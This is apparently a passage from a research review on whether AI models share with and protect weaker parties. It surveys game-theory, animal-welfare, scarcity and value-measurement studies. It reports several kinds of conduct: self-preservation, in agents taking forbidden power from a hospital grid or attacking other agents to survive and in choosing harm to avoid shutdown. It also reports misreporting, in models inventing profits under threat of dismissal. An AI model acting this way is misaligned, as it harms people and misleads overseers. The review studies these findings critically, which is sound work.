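In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers at each level. Six models never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but never cooperated at higher levels.

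When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. So high similarity gave the models a reason to cooperate that they otherwise lacked, while low similarity did not make them treat the other player worse than usual.

This looks like favouritism towards one's own kind, but the models' written reasoning mostly refers to self-interest. A player who expects the other to make the same choice can treat her own choice as a sign of what the other will do. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the other player matches her choice with probability b and otherwise defects, then

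average payoff from cooperating = 2b
average payoff from defecting = 1

Cooperating is the better choice for a player if b is above one half, the same threshold that Kundu and colleagues derive for their game. Philosophers dispute this way of reasoning, known as evidential decision theory, because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

A selfish agent that reasons like this has no grounds for cooperating with a partner who thinks very differently, or for helping someone powerless. The recipient in a dictator game, for example, makes no choice and so cannot match the giver's decision, however alike the two are.

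Self-interest does not fully explain why models cooperate with similar partners, because some also responded to meaningless similarity scores. When Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more at higher scores. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that such a score was noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. People can be swayed similarly. In one experiment, they were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. A prompt that stressed what a model has in common with humans might make it more cooperative towards them, but the effect would be fragile, since some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same comparison in terms of differences.

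### Animals and others with nothing to offer

Animals cannot return favours or make agreements, and most cannot do much to punish people who harm them. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models directed tractors in a simulated corn harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units out of roughly 200. Fuel never ran out, so sparing animals required little sacrifice. GPT-5.6 Terra brought in the best harvest and drove over only 0.4% of the animals, while GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%. Hitting a rock used up 10 units of fuel, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which rules out poor driving as the reason models hit animals.

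Those figures come from a version whose instructions listed moral conduct as one of three things that counted towards the team's score. With these instructions, five of six reasoning models had kill rates below 6%. When Brazilek and colleagues removed the reference to morality, the rate rose above 84% in all six. Even with the reference included, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18%, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

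The version in which morality doesn't count towards the score is the better test of a prosocial disposition, because in the other version sparing an animal serves the model's assigned goal. The models did very badly in that better test, even though the instructions told them to act as if the shift were real. They may still have treated the shift as a computer game, since the prompts gave each animal's position as grid coordinates. Many people would probably run over a pig in a video game without wanting to harm a real one.

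*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tested agents in a more realistic job. A customer might ask for an authentic spectacle in Seville, and the agent could book a bullfight, a flamenco show or one of several other outings. An agent choosing at random would have avoided harmful outings 65% of the time. The best of the ten models, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 19% of the time. Describing the company as one that cares about people, animals and places raised the avoidance rate by 48 percentage points on average. The harmful outing was always the closest match to the customer's request, so a human travel agent might well have booked it too.

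In the travel test, the agents avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%. They tended to avoid an activity more often if its effects on animals had received more public attention. This suggests they had learned which practices people criticise, rather than a general concern for animals. Of the four models that took both the travel and harvest tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in one and worst in the other.

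Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, compared seven models directly with people, using questionnaires from earlier psychological research.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with statements that put humans above animals (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Rescue one human or many dogs or pigs? | Favoured the human | Favoured the human more strongly, even against 100 animals |
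| Treat a human or a chimpanzee of equal mental capacity? | The human | No preference |
| Treat a human or a more capable chimpanzee? | The human | Five chose the chimpanzee, two had no preference |

The models may be giving weight to mental capacity where people give weight to species. When both patients were human, people only weakly favoured the more capable one, while nearly all the models favoured that patient strongly. This is troubling for anyone who hopes that AI will look after the weak, and if the same preference extended to AI systems more capable than humans, the models would favour those systems over humans. However, the descriptions drew attention to mental capacity, and the questionnaires may have been in the models' training data. These are also stated preferences about hypothetical patients.

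Human behaviour towards animals isn't a reassuring standard either. People score 3.6 on average, close to the middle of the scale, yet humans slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals a year. A model could score close to people and still treat a weaker party terribly.

Future generations cannot repay anyone either. In a 2014 experiment by Oliver Hauser and colleagues, groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise the next group got nothing. Most people held back, but a greedy minority usually took so much that the pool did not refill. When members voted on how much each would take, and everyone received the median amount, the pool refilled. Five copies of one model that always chose alike would have no such minority, so their pool would refill either every time or never.

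There is less evidence on how models treat weaker AI systems. *MORU*, a benchmark of 201 questions, covers aliens, digital minds and vulnerable humans. It is meant partly to check that training a model to care about animals doesn't damage its compassion for others. Models' answers to it are also stated preferences, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do if it could take a weaker system's computing time for itself.

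### Whether cooperation ends when repayment does

An AI that learned to cooperate because its partners could reward and punish it might stop cooperating once they could do neither. Humans would be in that position if AI systems came to hold far more power than humans do.

The last round of a repeated game directly tests whether a player cooperates when the partner has no later chance to respond. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 began at close to 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. The worry that cooperation depends on the partner's ability to respond therefore fits Gemini 3 Pro exactly, people fairly well and Claude Opus 4.6 much less.

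Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that they may simply not reason backwards from the end of the game. The most advanced models also played only one trial against each fixed strategy. A player who cooperates in the tenth round may be repaying the partner for cooperating in the previous nine, and someone who never had anything to offer could not count on such repayment.

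One reply is that humans also learned to cooperate through exchange, yet they give about 28% of their money to strangers in dictator games. Data from the prisoner's dilemma support a weaker version of this reply, that people cooperate less without the prospect of repayment but do not stop. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) cites an experiment in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time over 100 rounds with the same partner, but 28.5% of the time when their partners kept changing.

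Gao and Raffo's own tests, on five small and fairly old models, did not reproduce that drop in cooperation. Qwen 2.5 cooperated every time, whether or not its partners changed, and Phi Mini cooperated more when they did. These models would not stop cooperating when repayment ended, but perhaps only because their choices depended little on who their partners were.

How well human generosity carries over to AI depends on why people give to those who may never repay them. Andrew Delton and colleagues proposed in 2011 that people help strangers because our ancestors could rarely be sure they would never meet a stranger again. Suppose a helper gives up 1 unit of resources for a chance of starting a relationship worth 20 units. The helper gains on average if that chance is above 5%, so a habit of helping strangers could do better than trying to identify the few who would never return. AI models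 often don't face this uncertainty. They may be told in the prompt that this is the tenth round of ten, or that the recipient cannot refuse. Training that rewards a model for using this information would remove the uncertainty that, on this account, made people generous.

Human generosity has other sources, such as caring for children and teaching them to share, and language models have been trained on a great deal of text about both. Because the models have not learned mainly by trading favours, the argument that generosity ends when partners cannot repay it applies only weakly to them so far. It would apply more strongly if developers relied more on rewards from games and markets in which every partner can retaliate. Developers could add animals or much weaker agents to those settings, but they would have to reward good treatment themselves, because the weaker parties could not.

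## What model agents do when resources run short

In most of the games so far, a model had no use for the points it kept. Simulations of scarcity are closer to a real shortage, because an agent that runs out of energy drops out, or a shared lake dies if everyone takes too much. But none of these studies gave people the same task, so they show how models respond to pressure, not whether people would respond the same way.

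### Keeping a shared lake alive

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 language models in GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one model fish the same lake. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run succeeds if the fish last 12 months.

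From a full lake, the agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely, because the 50 tons left double to 100. If they take 12 each, the remaining 40 tons double to only 80, and the sustainable share falls to 8 tons each. If they keep trying to take 12, they empty the lake in the third month, after catching 32 tons each. At 10 tons a month, each would have caught 120 over the year. Even a selfish agent therefore catches more by holding back, as long as the others do too.

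GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going in only 53.3% of runs across the fishing scenario and equivalent versions with a pasture and a river. Most models never succeeded, and the smallest ones used everything up in the first month. Much of this looks like poor forecasting rather than greed. The more often a model chose a sustainable catch in separate test questions, the longer its resource lasted, and the correlation was very strong.

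Survival also improved by four months on average when Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They describe this as a form of moral reasoning, in which one asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable figure, so it may have helped mainly because they didn't have to calculate it themselves.

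In GovSim the fish can die out but the agents cannot starve. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, added starvation and did not tell agents how their catches affected the stock. They also gave each agent a starting norm, either altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish ("Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant"). If R is the stock left after fishing and K is the most the lake can hold, the stock grows each round by

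growth = r · R · (1 − R/K)

Growth is greatest when the lake is half full, at rK/4. The agents can therefore take at most 5% of the lake's capacity each round in the harsh environment (r = 0.2) and 15% in the rich one (r = 0.6).

Among simple rule-following programs, altruistic groups outlasted selfish ones in the harsh environment, but selfish groups did better in the rich one because altruists took too little and starved. Language models followed this pattern only in part. In the harsh environment, altruistic groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer than selfish ones, but groups of smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting norm. In the rich environment, groups of smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups lasted about 30 rounds with either norm, and DeepSeek-R1 groups often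 reached the limit of 50.

How long a group survives is therefore a poor measure of kindness. A group can fail because its members are greedy, because they misjudge how much the lake can supply, or because they take so little that someone starves.

### Taking power from hospitals

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) give agents a way to save themselves by hurting people. Four copies of one model each start with some power and use 1 unit per turn for 13 turns. An agent that reaches zero shuts down permanently. Agents can draw from a shared battery, transfer power to one another, or take 10 units from a city grid. According to the prompt, tapping the grid is forbidden and directly harms humans because the grid supplies hospitals and homes.

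An agent needs 12.5 units to last until the end. It starts with 30 under abundance and 15 under moderate supply, so in both cases it can survive without taking anything. Under scarcity it starts with 10, and the battery also holds 10. If each of the four agents draws 2.5 from the battery, all of them survive and nobody is harmed.

The table gives the average number of taps per run, over ten runs for each condition. The maximum is 52, reached when all four agents tap the grid every turn.

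| Model | Abundance | Moderate | Scarcity | Agents surviving scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 98% |
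| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |

Mohammadi and Yavari sort models into three overlapping groups. The "ethical" models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, almost never tapped the grid. The "exploitative" models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B) tapped it heavily in every condition. The "context-dependent" models, which include DeepSeek-R1 and also Qwen 2.5 72B, tapped it more when power was short. Mohammadi and Yavari also call models "principled" if their behaviour did not change significantly, but that label is generous for Gemma 3, which tapped the grid 10 to 14 times per run.

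Little of the tapping was needed for survival. One tap per agent is enough to survive scarcity, so four taps per run would save all four agents, but Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36. For all three exploitative models, most of the increase in tapping came as supply fell from abundant to moderate, when no agent needed extra power. In one log, a Gemini agent with 16 units on turn 5 described its power as dangerously low, although it would use at most nine units in the rest of the game.

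The ethical models refused to harm people but also failed to share well. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents drew almost exactly the battery's 10 units, enough to save all four, but fewer than half survived, so they must have divided the power unevenly. Hardly any model transferred power to another agent. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it made survival the agent's primary goal and warned that every turn spent talking uses up precious power.

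The proposed remedy gives each agent a score for guilt and another for satisfaction. Guilt jumps after a tap and then fades, while satisfaction rises when the agent transfers or receives power or joins others at a discussion table. When a score is high, the next prompt includes a description of that feeling, for example that the agent is guilty and has an impulse to put things right. Mohammadi and Yavari tried this on two of the worst models and compared it with describing the same feelings in the prompt from the start.

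| Taps per run under scarcity | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 36.0 | 31.3 |
| Feelings described from the start | 8.5 | 20.8 |
| Guilt and satisfaction scores | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Scores and a memory of past taps | 5.7 | 3.9 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 54% is in percentage points. Gemini's agents went from tapping the grid on 69% of turns to about 15%, a relative fall of more than three-quarters. The scores had a clear advantage over the plain description only for Qwen under scarcity. For Gemini, the description did about as well as the scores, and under abundance it did better for both models. Some agents that read about guilt in advance planned to tap the grid first and make amends later.

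Guilt felt after a tap cannot prevent the first one. With memory, Qwen made 3.9 taps, or about one per agent, which is all that survival requires. The remedy stopped most of the taps beyond that, but the hospitals still lost power.

### Gifts, attacks and votes

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) did not instruct the agents to survive. Their prompt describes a grid on which agents collect energy and die when it runs out. Agents can also reproduce, share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. The design follows Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for food. When energy was plentiful, some models shared often, although GPT-4o also attacked occasionally.

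In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared in 83.3% of trials, while GPT-4.1 did neither. These percentages are consistent with six trials per condition, so 83.3% would be five out of six. Killing the other agent could only delay the attacker's own death, by at most 20 turns.

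In Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, agents spend energy by thinking. Each call to a model costs

energy = 0.015 × tokens × √size

where tokens are the pieces of text the model generates and size is its number of parameters in billions. A thousand tokens cost a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units and a 9-billion one 45. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, and one that reaches zero stops until another agent donates to it. Five small models played for 30 rounds, with five runs per condition.

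Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated any. When told to maximise the group's total, the most generous agent, Gemma 4, spent 29% of its actions on donations and ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs. Nearly all donations went to the two largest models, which earned back less than half of the energy they spent. Reviving them probably lowered the total that the donors were trying to raise.

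When Hansen and colleagues also halved the number of jobs, groups did not collapse, and Gemma 4 still spent 24% of its actions on donations under the group goal. When they added an easy way to sabotage other agents' jobs, only one model used it, four times in total.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) added hunger and law-making to GovSim and tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of five agents needs 7 fish a round. The agents can write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote, including laws that expel a member. In the worst case, the lake shrinks until it yields only 28 fish a round, which is enough for four agents.

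When fish were plentiful, 75% of runs reached the end without starvation if agents could make laws, compared with 52.5% if they could not, although this difference is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Under fatal scarcity, only 2.5% did, even with laws. Agents often proposed expelling someone, but when the preview of such a law showed who would be expelled, it passed only 1.6% of the time across all conditions. Even the agents who would have stayed rarely voted for it.

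Two changes each raised the success rate under fatal scarcity to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40. The first let models reason at length before acting, and all 11 successful groups reduced their membership. The second gave each group a common fund of 100 fish. This was more than enough to cover a shortfall of 7 fish a round for 12 rounds, but 29 of the 40 groups still failed. Ten of the 11 that succeeded kept all five members. With the fund, groups almost stopped proposing expulsions, which suggests that the earlier proposals came from the shortage and not from a wish to be rid of other members.

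### Whether pressure lowers cooperation

Scarcity had different effects in these studies. It increased harm to humans in some of Mohammadi and Yavari's models, and GPT-4o attacked most when there was no food. In the Energy Society, by contrast, the danger of running out of energy prompted gifts. When Hansen and colleagues made thinking use equally little energy for all models, no model ran out and none donated, even under the group goal.

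In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) proposes that cooperation peaks at medium pressure, which would reconcile such findings. Sixteen Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had to eat a set amount of food each turn and could gather, trade or attack. Pasichnyk varied the required amount and counted completed trades.

| Food needed per turn | Trades | Turns played | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
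| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |

The total number of trades rises and then falls as pressure increases, but at the highest pressure in the table the agents had only 20 turns to trade before nearly all of them died. Per turn, they traded about twice as often as under the lowest pressure. Most levels were run only once, so the peak at 5 could also be chance. Trade also benefits both sides, so even a firm result would be weak evidence about whether agents give to someone with nothing to offer.

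Differences in design probably explain more of the disagreement. The Energy Society shows that the assigned goal matters a great deal. Whether help can achieve anything also matters a great deal. A donation in the Energy Society brings an agent back, whereas energy shared between two agents with no food only delays a death. Rehm found the same pattern in votes on a fixed law that removed one agent. Agents accepted their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful and it would have saved nobody, and 34% under fatal scarcity.

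The studies also measure different things. A model might refuse to harm outsiders and still fail to share with its own group, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the battery. Good conduct by one model also doesn't extend to its whole family. Claude 3.5 Haiku spared its neighbour in Masumori and Ikegami's test, but in Pasichnyk's simulation the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents attacked one another 61 times in the run with the most trades.

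The Afghan farmers described earlier kept sharing in lean seasons without being told to. The closest parallel among the models is Gemma 4, whose donations fell only from 29% to 24% of its actions when resources ran short. This held only when Gemma 4 was instructed to care about the group.

### A stake or a story

A person who runs out of food dies, but when a simulated agent "dies", the program stops prompting the model for that character's next move, and the same model goes on answering other requests. The threat might still act as a stake if the prompt triggers a tendency in the model to keep itself running. Or the model may be continuing a story about a character in danger, and such characters often fight. Hansen and colleagues say they use "survival" only as an analogy.

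Masumori and Ikegami argue that the models have a genuine survival instinct. When they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. They reason that GPT-4o had taken the threat seriously until the sentence removed it. But the sentence also changes what kind of story the prompt begins, so a model that was only continuing the story would also be expected to behave differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with or without the sentence, and with six trials per condition, even GPT-4o's drop could be chance.

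Another of their tests gave less support to the idea that models have a survival instinct. In a single line of instructions, they told agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a deadly poison zone. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went into the poison every time, so the instruction was enough to override any drive to survive they may have had.

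Wording had an even larger effect on the votes in Rehm's study. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after a note about self-interest. A stable concern for survival should not vary that much with wording. Without such notes, the models tended to favour themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for 85% of its own bills to expel another agent and 3% of its own bills to expel itself. A model writing a believable character would vote the same way, so this pattern isn't clear evidence of self-preservation.

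The clearest sign of storytelling comes from *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on 1,000 scenarios in which an AI could avoid being shut down by doing something harmful. Each model had to write a "superficial" thought for users to see and a hidden "inner" thought, and make a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. Lu and colleagues treat the inner thought as a guide to what the model would really do. But asking a model for both a public thought and a secret one is practically asking it to write a character with something to hide. One Qwen model also showed the opposite pattern, choosing harm in 25.3% of superficial thoughts and 1.3% of inner ones, which is hard to explain if inner thoughts reveal a hidden will to survive.

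Lu and colleagues also told four models that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal, then had them write a company's annual reports. All four reported accurately in two profitable years. By the third year of losses, three of them invented profits in four out of five runs. There were no losses to hide in the profitable years, so this comparison can't show whether the false reports came from the threat of dismissal or from a tendency to please the company's board.

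To find out whether a model has a stake in continuing to operate or is only continuing a story about survival, researchers would have to vary the facts and the wording separately. Suppose an agent has a computing budget that it can check and can top up by taking from other users. In half the runs, the run ends when the budget is empty. In the other half, the budget refills automatically, and the agent can see from past records that it always has. Within each half, the prompt describes running out as "death" in some runs and as "the end of the budget" in others. If the model has a stake in continuing to operate, it should take more when the records show that the run will end, whichever wording is used. If it is continuing a story, the word "death" should affect how much it takes more than the records do.

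An agent might also want to keep running only to finish its job, so some trials should threaten the budget after the job is done. In a simpler check that needs no real budget, researchers could repeat the hospital experiment but have the model decide on behalf of another agent whose power is running out. If it taps the grid just as often for the other agent, the tapping does not depend on concern for its own survival.

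## How the values of AI models are measured

Agents in simulated shortages respond so strongly to their assigned goal and the wording of the prompt that their behaviour in one simulation is a poor guide to the next. Some researchers therefore try to measure a model's values more generally, usually from many small choices, hoping to predict what it will do in untested situations. To be useful for the question of sharing, a measure has to show how much the model would give up for someone else.

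### Concern for others as an angle

Psychologists use the term "social value orientation" for the weight a person puts on other people's outcomes relative to her own. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a test that expresses it as a single angle. The person makes six choices, each from a range of ways to allocate points to herself and a stranger. If S is the average she allocates to herself and O the average she allocates to the stranger, then

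angle = arctan((O − 50) / (S − 50))

Suppose she always picks the most equal option on offer.

| Choice | One end of the range (self, other) | Other end | Her pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 63, 68 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 75, 75 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |

Her averages are 82.2 for herself and 74.7 for the stranger, so her angle is arctan(24.7/32.2), or about 37.5°. Murphy and colleagues call people between 22.45° and 57.15° prosocial and those above that range altruistic. People between −12.04° and 22.45° are individualistic, and those below −12.04° are competitive, meaning they will accept less themselves to keep the other person further behind.

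People who want equality and people who want the largest combined total can get nearly the same angle. Someone who cares only about the combined total will get an angle between 37.1° and 52.9°. Nine optional questions separate the two motives. Among 79 consistently prosocial people, 54% were closer to wanting equality and 45% to wanting the largest total.

The test is also too coarse to detect slight kindness. In the first choice, the chooser gets 85 points whatever the stranger gets. A person who gives the stranger 85 here but takes the most for herself in every other choice scores 7.8°, which was the most common score in the sample. In those other choices, the stranger gains at most about 2.4 points for each point the chooser gives up. Someone who would give up one point only if the stranger gained ten would therefore also score 7.8°, and the test would class her as individualistic.

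People's scores are stable. When 46 people took the test twice, a week apart, 41 stayed in the same category. Their choices could cost them money, because the researchers chose some participants by lottery and paid out one of their decisions. But among 100 other people, the angle correlated only weakly (0.24) with cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers have given the test to language models since at least 2023, when *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* was published. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with reasoning switched off. Their average angles all fell between about 8° and 37°, which are also two of the most common human scores. But the models' scores are less stable than people's. GPT-5.4 looked self-interested when it chose as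 a participant and prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose. Listing the same options in reverse lowered the average angle for Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano and raised it for GPT-5.4.

The angles also did not predict how the models played a centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking 75% of a growing pot. When Saponara and colleagues instead gave the models real people's answers to the test and told them to act accordingly, models given more prosocial answers passed more often. This brought their play closer to that of the human sample. The prompt also named the category each set of answers belonged to, so the models may simply have followed the label. The models can evidently imitate a prosocial player, but this does not show that they are prosocial themselves.

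### From forced choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a model's whole ranking of possible outcomes. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times in each order.

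The next step is to fit a random-utility model, which treats the value of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is one half, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices, then predicts choices left out of the fit. Good predictions indicate that a single ranking lies behind the answers.

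The predictions were better for more capable models. These models also had fewer contradictory preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. Choosing by coin flip would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in under 1%.

To compare goods, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities and fitted a curve for each good:

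U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

Here N might be the number of lives saved in a country. If two countries have the same a, the number of lives in country B that the model treats as equal to one life in country A is

N = exp((b_A − b_B) / a)

If a is 1 and the two values of b differ by 2.3, one life in A is worth ten in B. If they differ by 1.6, it is worth five. Small differences in fitted utility can therefore make some people's lives appear to be worth much more than others'.

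GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and one atheist life as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

Most of these choices show how a model ranks other people against one another. The model gives up nothing in making them, so they don't show how much it would give up for any of those people. The fitted utilities don't show this either, because their scale comes from how consistent the answers are. If a model always chose saving a stranger over receiving a parrot, the two outcomes would have very different utilities, whether it cared about the stranger a little or a lot.

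### How much the rankings depend on the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the rankings produced by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed with the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels of the questions. The rankings stayed very similar, even when the question followed pages of unrelated software code.

The order of the options had more effect. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the models have to choose one option. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted rankings predict choices better across many models. We would also expect this improvement if the models simply favoured one letter, but only when the outcomes were close.

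Letting a model express indifference matters most for the findings about human lives. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, using answer scales with and without a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as before, when the scale had no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair when it had one.

The neutral answers suggest that forcing a choice can make a weak leaning look like a firm hierarchy. But GPT-4o may have learned that "No preference" is the acceptable answer to a question about the worth of nationalities. A better test would keep the neutral option and offer a choice between saving one Japanese person and saving five Americans. A model that valued all lives equally would save the five Americans, while a model that really valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would save the Japanese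 person.

Context is a harder problem than wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues had five models choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, either with no stated purpose or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before they answered. The broad ranking hardly changed between contexts (the average correlation was 0.96), so the original finding of an overall order held up. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

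The rankings of human lives were among the less stable. For one Qwen model, the correlation between the two most different contexts was only 0.42, although for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it never fell below 0.96. Claude was inconsistent about AI self-modification, however. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

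Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates as ratios of two utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This can't be compared directly with the ten-to-one figure for lives, which is a ratio of quantities. The shifts may not be changes in the model's own values. A model drafting a Reddit post might choose what it expects the user or the readers to prefer, though the reason for the choice makes little difference to anyone it affects.

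### Whether a preferred outcome changes behaviour

A ranking matters more if it affects what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the utility fitting on seven newer models. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other models judged the entries without knowing the prize.

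| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. A plain request for effort improved the models' work, so they could have done better, but a preferred outcome did not improve it.

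In three of the four groups of outcomes, however, both the preferred and the less preferred prize saved lives, for example of people from different countries, so someone who cared about everyone would work equally hard for both. The models' work was also no better when they were offered a preferred outcome than when they were offered none, which gives more reason to doubt that they care about others. They may have doubted that the sponsor existed, but they did worse work when the prize would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore the stated consequences altogether.

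Zhou and Ackerman also describe work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. An elicited preference may therefore influence which charity a model recommends without improving its work for that charity.

### When the model must do what it chooses

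A stated preference is what a model says it would choose, and a revealed preference is what it chooses when it has to carry out or live with the choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose in light of those values. Wang and colleagues argue that some earlier work on revealed preferences still relied on hypothetical cases, such as telling a model that it controls a runaway trolley.

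Their own study, from August 2026, required 20 models to do the task they picked. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. In another they chose which of two questions to answer, and in a third which of two professional tasks to begin. (The researchers cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens, but the models did not know this would happen.)

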